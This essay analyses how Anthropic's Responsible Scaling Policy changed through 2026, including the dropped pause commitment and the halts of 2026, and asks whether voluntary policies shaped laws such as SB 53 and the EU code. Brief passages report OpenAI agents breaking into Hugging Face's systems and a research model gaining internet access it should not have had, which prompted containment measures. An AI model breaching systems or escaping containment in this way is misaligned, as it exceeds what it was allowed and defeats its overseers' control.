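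A company that would rather not declare an emergency can also change its policy. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first hear of a looser rule on the day it applies.

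### How the promise changed

The company's own changelog covers nine versions. These are the changes with the most bearing on when Anthropic would stop, or on who could check its reasoning:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause training or delay release when protections fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise, broadens the escape clause, and no longer requires ASL-3 protections for early signs of self-replication |
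| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic is still free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
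| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research |

Version 2.0 kept the central commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate protections. But it changed the response to a model that could replicate itself, the only danger for which Anthropic had spelled out a test in 2023. Under the new version, passing the test led to further testing and faster preparation of protections, rather than to ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had included self-replication while it developed a better sense of the threats, and now thought that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 protections.

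Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced the published autonomy tasks without updating the policy. In response to the late tests, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. The lapse was trivial and the reason sensible, but the company had relaxed a requirement after failing to meet it.

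### Whether Anthropic defined ASL-4 on time

In March 2025, less than two months before it first activated ASL-3 protections, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 abilities and their warning signs before training an ASL-3 model. It argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in numbered levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

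Anthropic did name some more advanced abilities in the same update. One threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction. Two others covered models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. But Anthropic did not publish a set of tests for these abilities, and GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write that the ASL-4 protections "were never clearly defined". Karnofsky also accepts that the old policy gave little detail about those protections.

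Anthropic had partly defined the abilities by the original deadline, but not the warning signs. It did not technically break the promise, because it withdrew it first, but the result was the same for anyone who had relied on it.

### Loosening ASL-3 security before using it

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the set of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The requirement had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place.

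Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger was large numbers of amateurs getting help with weapons. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible for amateurs, though a thief could publish the weights, which would also give many people access to an unguarded model.

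Karnofsky's account suggests that staff had never agreed on what the standard meant. Some thought it should protect against even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met even without its most ambitious new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

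The May amendment adopted the lower standard. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but because it changed the standard just before applying it, nobody can tell whether the company would have held back Opus 4 to meet the stricter one.

### What version 3.0 removed

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without protections that kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language in version 3.0. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second column unilaterally.

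Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections are in the first column. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights, which the old policy would have required at higher levels, is only in the second. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could lower them if its rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

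Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. The old policy required an affirmative case for the safety of any model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Two weeks after admitting how hard it was to rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which AI would double the pace of AI progress. It had still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the immediate loss was small, but it was no longer obliged to write such a report at the old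 threshold.

Some promises to delay survive in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold, and they depend on Anthropic's rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
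| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Anything else | No promised delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

One careless or secretive rival is enough to put Anthropic in the last row, because the company needs strong evidence that all of them are careful. If four rivals are close behind and each has an independent 70% chance of being careful and able to show it, the chance that all four are is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The more companies there are near the front, the less likely Anthropic is to have to delay.

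### Karnofsky's case for removing the promise

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the writing of version 3.0. He says he and METR had three goals in 2023: to give companies an urgent reason to build protections, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers and how to address them. By his account, a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. He thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but he never relied on it.

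This is a fair account of Karnofsky's own position. In *We're Not Ready* he hoped that wide agreement on conditional pausing would lead to regulation, and ARC Evals had proposed an escape clause from the start. But it doesn't accurately describe how Anthropic presented its policy to the British government in 2023, when the company singled out the commitment to pause. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

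Karnofsky's practical argument concerns ASL-4. Most people at the company understood the old policy to require it eventually to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cites the research institute RAND, which wrote that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

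He also did not think Anthropic should stop alone. He believed that companies not far behind would treat its pause as an opportunity, and that a pause in the grey zone would not persuade the public. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to sound the alarm, but he objects to promising one in advance.

According to Karnofsky, the distant goal was already harming the company's safety work. Staff had prepared urgently for ASL-3, but for ASL-4 they could try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement did not take effect soon. The commitment also put pressure on the people deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

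Karnofsky credits the old policy with making models harder to jailbreak. Researchers worked on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to block help with weapons, largely because of pressure from the policy. Making the filters work meant fitting them into the company's products, keeping their running costs low, handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and getting the partners that sell Anthropic's models to use the filters too. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks a published goal with the leadership's support got them to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

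Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public to show that it had met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky found that when staff wanted to weaken a safeguard, they would later remember that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged such changes but did not prevent them.

The policy led Anthropic to build up its security team faster, but he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from less glamorous improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

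Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as a runner may go faster chasing a personal best than chasing a world record. The new policy therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic will report on but does not treat as hard commitments. He expects the prospect of embarrassment and annoyed managers to provide most of the motivation that the threat of a pause did.

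That seems right for goals such as better filters, where meeting the target costs a company far less than stopping would. The new approach also changes the purpose of the targets. The old levels were based on what would keep the risk low, which Karnofsky says is incompatible with his new approach. A company can now meet all its goals and still be running a risk it considers too high.

### The critics' case

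In the forum discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. When the critic asked whether the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push forward AI capabilities, employees almost always answered that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that people should hold Anthropic to. None had said that it applied only if other companies adopted similar policies. The critic argued that if this had been a condition, Anthropic could have written it into the policy.

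Anthropic had done so since October 2024, in the footnote to version 2.0. The complaint is therefore strongest about the policy's first year and about what employees told people afterwards. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe its commitment was binding and did not correct them.

A more basic objection is that a company's commitment to pause is not a promise if the company can revise it at will. Hubinger had earlier defended the policy by saying it made clear when Anthropic would pause. He replied to the objection that this was still true because the text stated the conditions, and that whether Anthropic could change them was a separate matter. The critic answered that the text had always left out the decisive condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders would still have to think a pause was a good idea when the time came.

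Both are partly right. The written conditions let outsiders notice when Anthropic changed its mind, which a vague assurance would not have done. But the conditions could not make the company stop, because the people bound by them could also replace them.

Another participant accused Karnofsky of misleading people by presenting the change as normal revision. The participant said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections as it learned, not to drop the "if-then" structure that had been the policy's main safety argument, and that some had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

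Others pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, stood to make a lot of money from Anthropic. That interest doesn't refute their arguments, but it is a reason to want someone other than the company's leaders to decide whether a pause has become unreasonable.

Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more positive on closer study. They thought that Anthropic had three options:

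- Keep the promise and really pause, which would mean falling behind.
- Keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt the company to claim that its models added little risk.
- Drop the promise, explain why, and offer more openness in return.

They preferred the last, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Admitting that a promise won't be kept is better than pretending it will, but the company's leaders decide whether to keep it. The same reasoning would excuse any company that announced early enough that it would not honour a commitment.

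The two also argued that in giving up a pause, Anthropic had lost a credible way to show that it took the danger seriously, which might have prompted others to act. They said a report that admits high risk and justifies carrying on would not do this. Eleven other companies had published similar policies, and the pair worried that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without becoming more open. They suggested that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

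Zvi Mowshowitz judges Anthropic by its conduct as a whole. In October 2026 he called it "a frustrating company" that can be the best of the alternatives and still insufficient (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He wrote in December that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he disputes Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory that Anthropic improves the industry by leading it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate".

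### The halts of 2026

Within months of version 3.0, both leading American developers stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage that trains models by trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI went further, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company had also begun to require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

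On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment for the next generation of models than it had at the time. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, but continued smaller-scale research.

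Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. Both can be correct, because a delay can use up much of one company's lead while barely slowing the field.

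This is also the strongest evidence for Karnofsky's view that a lone pause achieves little. It is equally strong evidence against relying on voluntary policies, since a company that accepts a real commercial cost may give the world less than a week of extra time.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. On the forum thread *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause that the chief executive had announced so publicly. Outsiders cannot see the schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed. Amodei says the company now works with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees, and they would be better able to check.

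A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it wants. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, the historian and media scholar Dave Karpf raised a more general doubt in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

### Whether a threshold triggered any of them

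OpenAI's September halt came after a model reached the internet when it should not have, a containment failure the company could recognize without a capability test. The August pause also followed an incident, and OpenAI responded by rewriting its rules. Neither looks like the mechanism ARC Evals had imagined, in which a test reveals a danger before anything has gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify, because the company had just reported that it had met a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced the change through the company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on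 its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which was a twofold acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic's public report said only that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR calculated from the confidential version that it was 1.97, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been reached. A week before the date Anthropic's report covered, the company had narrowed the definition of the threshold. Under the new wording, steady AI progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without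 AI's help.

Amodei announced the delay less than three weeks after the filing, which suggests a link between the finding and the delay, though he did not say there was one. The policy does not require a delay at this threshold. It commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment and outside review of its reports. The appendix would require a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead or if all its close rivals had strong protections. Amodei said that American companies are only a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely, and he did not claim that every rival was well protected.

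The old policy would probably have required much more. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously used the version 3.0 threshold to define its highest level of automated research, at which Karnofsky expected the company would have to protect its weights from states. Under that rule, Anthropic could have faced a years-long pause when it trained the models it expected to cross the threshold, unless it used the escape clause.

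The company declared that it had met the threshold only after it had removed the penalty for doing so, which may lend some support to Karnofsky's prediction that Risk Reports would be more candid without such penalties. But the declaration appeared in a share prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose bad news, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

The delay also has no published test for whether security and alignment are good enough to begin. Amodei gave only its length, a month, and those two areas to improve. In that respect, the delay is more like the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter than the pause Hubinger had defended.

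In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it.

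## Whether voluntary policies led to binding rules

If companies cannot be relied on to stop by themselves, RSPs matter mostly for their effect on the law. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano expected RSPs to help bring about effective regulation, and Hubinger's plan depended on such regulation. Critics feared that governments would accept the policies instead of making rules.

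Campos expected a weak first law to leave "very little time to update regulations," while Hubinger thought "new policy windows" would keep opening. Governments have since made enough rules to check both predictions.

### What lawmakers took from the policies

Williams and Freund of GovAI write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In Europe, the influence is clearest in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out the Act's duties for the most capable models. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is similar to the California and New York laws.

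The details of the state laws below come mainly from two 2026 summaries, *New York RAISE Act* by the trade publication The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Rules | Start | What they share with RSPs | What they add | What could make a developer stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days, quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections | The developer's own framework, if it promises to stop |
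| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The developer's own framework, if it promises to stop |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same as the other two states | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No separate duty to stop appears in the summaries |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with gradual enforcement | Risk levels based mainly on what a model can do | Safety and security reports | The developer's own finding that the risk is unacceptable |

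California and New York require large developers to have a safety framework and follow it, as a commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out. Neither state specifies a dangerous ability or test result at which work has to stop. Each company decides what to promise in its framework, and the state can punish it for breaking those promises.

Making companies' own commitments enforceable improves on a purely voluntary policy, but it gives them a reason to promise less. A company may break the law if it commits to pause and then carries on, but not if it never made the commitment. The penalty is also small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue.

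SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the promise to pause from its own policy. The promise was still there when the law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic removed it the next month. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had recently published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, rather than using the policy the public knew as its safety promise.

The commenter asked Karnofsky how these laws differed from one that would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments. The main difference is who writes the condition. California and New York could have named the abilities that require stronger protections, or let companies write their own conditions while requiring a regulator's approval to loosen them, but they did neither.

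### Why the pause was left behind

Karnofsky agrees that requiring companies to have something like an RSP is a large part of the most promising regulation so far. He attributes the absence of a pause to what lawmakers find acceptable. In his experience, they care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without unduly slowing the AI industry, so they find it much easier to require practices companies already follow than new ones.

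If that is right, laws based on company policies were always likely to leave out the pause. Companies were already publishing frameworks and testing their models, so lawmakers could require both without disrupting anyone. No company had stopped for long because its policy required it, so lawmakers who wanted to require stopping had no working example to copy. Hubinger had expected that once 80% of companies followed a standard, governments would find it easy to extend it to the rest. But a company can follow a conditional commitment for years without triggering its condition, so wide adoption shows that companies will make such a promise but is weak evidence that they will keep it.

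Karnofsky originally hoped that RSPs would set a minimum for regulation if governments wanted strong action, and thought they might be the best option available if governments did not. By 2026 he put more weight on a narrower mechanism, in which companies adopt more and more safety measures that do not slow them down and regulators gradually make those measures compulsory. He still wanted companies to say what the whole industry would need to do, in case the politics changed.

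The state laws also resemble what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had requested. *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an essay in which Amodei recommended "light-touch rules" that would make companies disclose their RSPs and how they implement them. He opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internal workings, because he thought the methods were too new for anyone to know what a law should require. Hubinger had also wanted to wait for a reliable test before requiring this.

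### The European condition

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not think the world had come close to regulation that requires "specific ambitious risk mitigations" or a pause under certain circumstances. The same commenter replied that the European code already does this. Under its Measure 4.2, a developer may develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The commenter added that developers make this judgement with RSP methods, and that the code is still regulation even though it is written in European legal language.

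The commenter is right that Measure 4.2 is a conditional pause. It covers development as well as release, unlike the White House commitments of 2023. It is also harder to escape than a company promise, because Anthropic cannot delete it as it could its own commitment to pause.

Karnofsky is right that the code does not require specific protections. Developers largely choose how much risk to accept, so a developer has to stop only if its own analysis puts the risk above the limit it chose. That analysis can be lenient, as METR's objections to Anthropic's first Risk Report suggest. Measure 4.2 will constrain developers in practice only if European regulators are willing to reject their judgement.

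A reviewer of *RSPs are pauses done right* wrote at the start of 2025 that the AI Act was the closest thing to a binding version of Hubinger's plan, but that it might not last because the EU had limited leverage over technology companies. The reviewer also thought parts of the rules might prove so unreasonable that companies would have to ignore them or leave the European market.

Campos was more hopeful, even though he thought some of the confusion in RSPs had carried over into the code. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, he presented the code as a step towards a global standard for managing AI risk. He argued that a single measure is harder to game when it serves a higher-level one. Enforcement for new models had in principle begun on 2 August 2025, but he expected regulators to proceed gradually because companies cannot change their practices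 immediately. He expected enforcement to have a significant effect by the middle of 2026.

### Government orders without a scaling policy

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

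The order did not depend on Anthropic's policy or on any threshold the company had set. It took two finished products off the market for 19 days, which counts against Hubinger's expectation that governments would be reluctant to give up existing value. However, briefly interrupting one company is still far easier than pausing every company for a long time.

The order was quicker than an RSP and compulsory, but outsiders had no published rule to judge it by. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Without published conditions, a company cannot know which protections to build in advance, and the public cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger or to something else. RSP advocates had wanted written conditions to prevent these problems. State laws brought more openness but, unlike the federal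 order, could not stop a model.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

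The court test creates a legal power to stop a model, which the state laws lack. But the government would have to prove the danger, and Karnofsky's account of the grey zone suggests that it rarely could. If a developer with full access to its model cannot show that the risk is high, a government lawyer with less access would struggle to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic's own policy had also recommended a different approach for the whole industry. Karnofsky described it as a regime inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers would have to make a case that the risks were low but would have some freedom in how they made it. He wanted Anthropic to be able to support the recommendations if governments asked what would keep the danger down. On the reported terms, the bill reversed this burden of proof. Anthropic may have thought that nothing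 stronger could pass, but a company that says it cannot stop alone has a particular reason to ask for a law that could make all developers stop.

Williams and Freund had made a similar criticism in the spring. They thought that if Anthropic believed only strong regulation could solve the problem of competition, it should campaign harder for it. Under Karnofsky's post, defenders replied that Anthropic had supported regulation, funded political groups that favour it, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and tried out independent reviews. One critic welcomed the opposition to the moratorium but thought none of these efforts would bind the company to a costly decision. The critic also noted that Anthropic had justified its political funding partly by the need for "flexible regulation" and for America to stay ahead in AI.

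### Whether there was enough time

Hubinger was right that lawmakers would have more than one chance. The European code, three state laws, a federal executive order and competing bills in Congress came within about three years of the first RSP. Some later rules are stricter than earlier ones. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and Illinois was the first to require yearly independent audits.

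However, the rules improved mostly by requiring companies to disclose more, and much less by forbidding more. Campos had expected lawmakers to choose a version that seemed to involve no conflict between safety and progress, and the state laws largely fit that description. He had also doubted that lawmakers could strengthen it quickly enough. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

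Political interest did not rise steadily with AI's importance. Karnofsky thinks companies introduced RSPs when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. Well-known scientists had started warning about catastrophe a few months earlier, and the British summit and an American executive order on AI soon followed. Karnofsky wrote that someone who projected that progress forward from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. Hubinger's argument could hold even if interest sometimes fell, but only if a later opportunity was at least as useful as the one that existed when he wrote.

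Adoption of policies also looks better than the reviewer expected in early 2025. The reviewer saw no likely way for 80% of companies to have a reasonable RSP before AI became very powerful, and pointed out that even Anthropic had not yet added its ASL-4 requirements. A year later, twelve companies had frameworks. A commenter on Karnofsky's post listed those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but said they were "absolutely not" all equally detailed or well followed. Another asked about the Chinese developers Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu. The industry had come close to Hubinger's 80% by one count, but no one has established how many of the twelve have the reasonable policies the reviewer asked for.

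### How participants judge the strategy now

The reviewer's main conclusion in early 2025 was that Hubinger's title was wrong for voluntary policies but could be "roughly right" for policies that governments imposed through international regulation. The reviewer still thought voluntary RSPs were useful, at least if companies said openly when they would proceed without a reasonable level of safety.

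Hubinger replied that his post had emphasised regulation as strongly as it could, since government action was a step in his plan. The reviewer accepted that the body did so and objected mainly to the title. A later reader wrote in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* that the world had got voluntary RSPs without the regulation, except perhaps in Europe.

By February 2026 Hubinger had largely given up on this route. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that his case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was "now extremely unlikely to happen". He advised readers to put less weight on that case and said that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relied on transparency instead. His 2023 argument had made regulation a necessary step, so if that step fails, the argument no longer supports the claim that RSPs are the best way to get a pause.

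Karnofsky had hoped that RSPs would help build agreement on regulation strong enough to keep risks low, and he wrote that he was "sad and disappointed" by how little interest there was in it. But he considered that lack of interest old news and was enthusiastic about the new policy, which he thought could reduce risk without such regulation.

In the same discussion, Habryka drew the strongest conclusion against the strategy. He wrote that about three years earlier, the AI safety community had faced a choice between asking policymakers to slow AI development directly and asking them and the companies to agree on conditions for slowing down later. He thought most of its effort had gone into the second plan, which had failed. "If-then commitments are dead", he wrote, because there were no clear tests to serve as the "if" and no dependable promises to serve as the "then". He urged people working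 on such commitments to consider campaigning for immediate limits.

Habryka had in mind measures such as legal liability for harm caused by AI, taxes on AI chips, extensive audits, moratoriums on new data centres, and licensing, rather than a sudden worldwide halt, though he suspected that licensing would backfire. He would judge a rule by how much it slowed the growth of AI capabilities now and how much easier it made further slowing. He did not think a short pause in the past few years would have been useful by itself, but he would have supported one because it would have made later pauses more likely. Hubinger had defended weak RSPs on the same grounds, that an early success makes the next one easier, but the two disagreed about which early success to seek.

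A reply that appears to be by Karnofsky accepted that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable, but argued that the evidence counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. The writer had seen roughly no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs or slowing AI immediately, and more for rules based on tests and conditional commitments. Lawmakers had used computing-power thresholds only to decide which companies had to report. The writer also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause, because the earlier pause would have hardly reduced the risk and researchers would have lost years of useful alignment work.

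Habryka answered that members of Congress who worried about AI had made direct proposals more often than conditional ones, in his experience. He cited SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and Senator Bernie Sanders's support for a data centre moratorium. He acknowledged that many supporters of data centre moratoriums were responding to environmental worries, which he thought were confused. He had heard no serious proposal to tie government action to a test of a model's abilities.

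The two were counting different things. Habryka's examples are mostly proposals, while the enacted state laws contain company frameworks but no direct limits on AI progress, so the reply is stronger on enacted law. But those laws also lack the conditions for stopping that were central to RSPs, which supports Habryka's claim that lawmakers did not adopt the conditional plan either. Both sides could also cite the European rules as support. Habryka thought they were closer to direct regulation because their duties apply to developers immediately, while the commenter who cited Measure 4.2 saw RSP methods in them.

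Another participant had campaigned for a conditional treaty and would gladly have accepted an unconditional pause, but found no interest in either. This participant thought weak political support was holding regulation back more than poor tests were, so the money spent on tests should have gone to raising public awareness and lobbying.

### Why the alternative is hard to judge

Whether RSPs helped depends on which laws governments would have passed without them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first RSP, so RSPs could have influenced at most part of its later content. Without company frameworks to copy, US lawmakers might have passed no AI safety laws, or they might have considered liability and licensing more seriously.

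RSP supporters' statements also affected the politics they were trying to predict, as a critic had warned in the discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*. When respected groups call a measure unrealistic, they can help cause the failure that later seems to prove them right. The lack of support for a pause in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about what was possible in 2023 than it appears. The same applies to Habryka's side, since conditional rules may have failed partly because critics campaigned against them.

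The participants also disagree about how much talent and funding the strategy drew from other AI safety work. Habryka at first estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved towards conditional commitments. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, replied that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety immediately before joining. Another participant then named 14 METR employees who had been involved in the field for years. Barnes answered that many of them had been students, grantmakers or part-time researchers, and that Anthropic had hired far more experienced safety researchers than METR had.

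The dispute narrowed when the reply that appears to be Karnofsky's pointed out that RSPs had often provided a way to organise safety work that people would have done anyway. Habryka agreed that he had overstated the proportions and suggested that the policy accounted for perhaps 15–20% of the work at Anthropic, which he had estimated employed almost half of the field's safety talent. Together these figures imply that Anthropic's policy directed about 8–10% of the field's work, though this leaves out METR, other evaluation groups and rival companies. Even if everyone accepted a figure, they would still have to guess what the people doing that work would have achieved by lobbying instead.

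An example with invented numbers shows how easily the verdict can change. Suppose that without RSPs there was a 10% chance of a strong law, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by half, and a 20% chance of a weak disclosure law. With RSPs, the chance of a strong law falls to 5% and the chance of a weak one rises to 80%. The result depends on how much good a weak law does:

| Risk reduction from a weak law | Expected reduction without RSPs | Expected reduction with RSPs |
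|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 10.5% |

RSPs are the better option in this example if a weak law cuts the risk by more than about 4%. A disclosure law might cut it that much if it exposed a dangerous lapse in time for someone to act, but it might have almost no effect if companies only published reassuring documents. The calculation also leaves out any effect a weak law has on the chance of a later strong one.

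Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment could also push lawmakers either way. Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude that the companies' talk about safety meant little, since they did not plan to take the necessary measures themselves, or instead that companies could not keep risk low without help from the law and that existing transparency requirements were inadequate. He thought both conclusions were mostly true.
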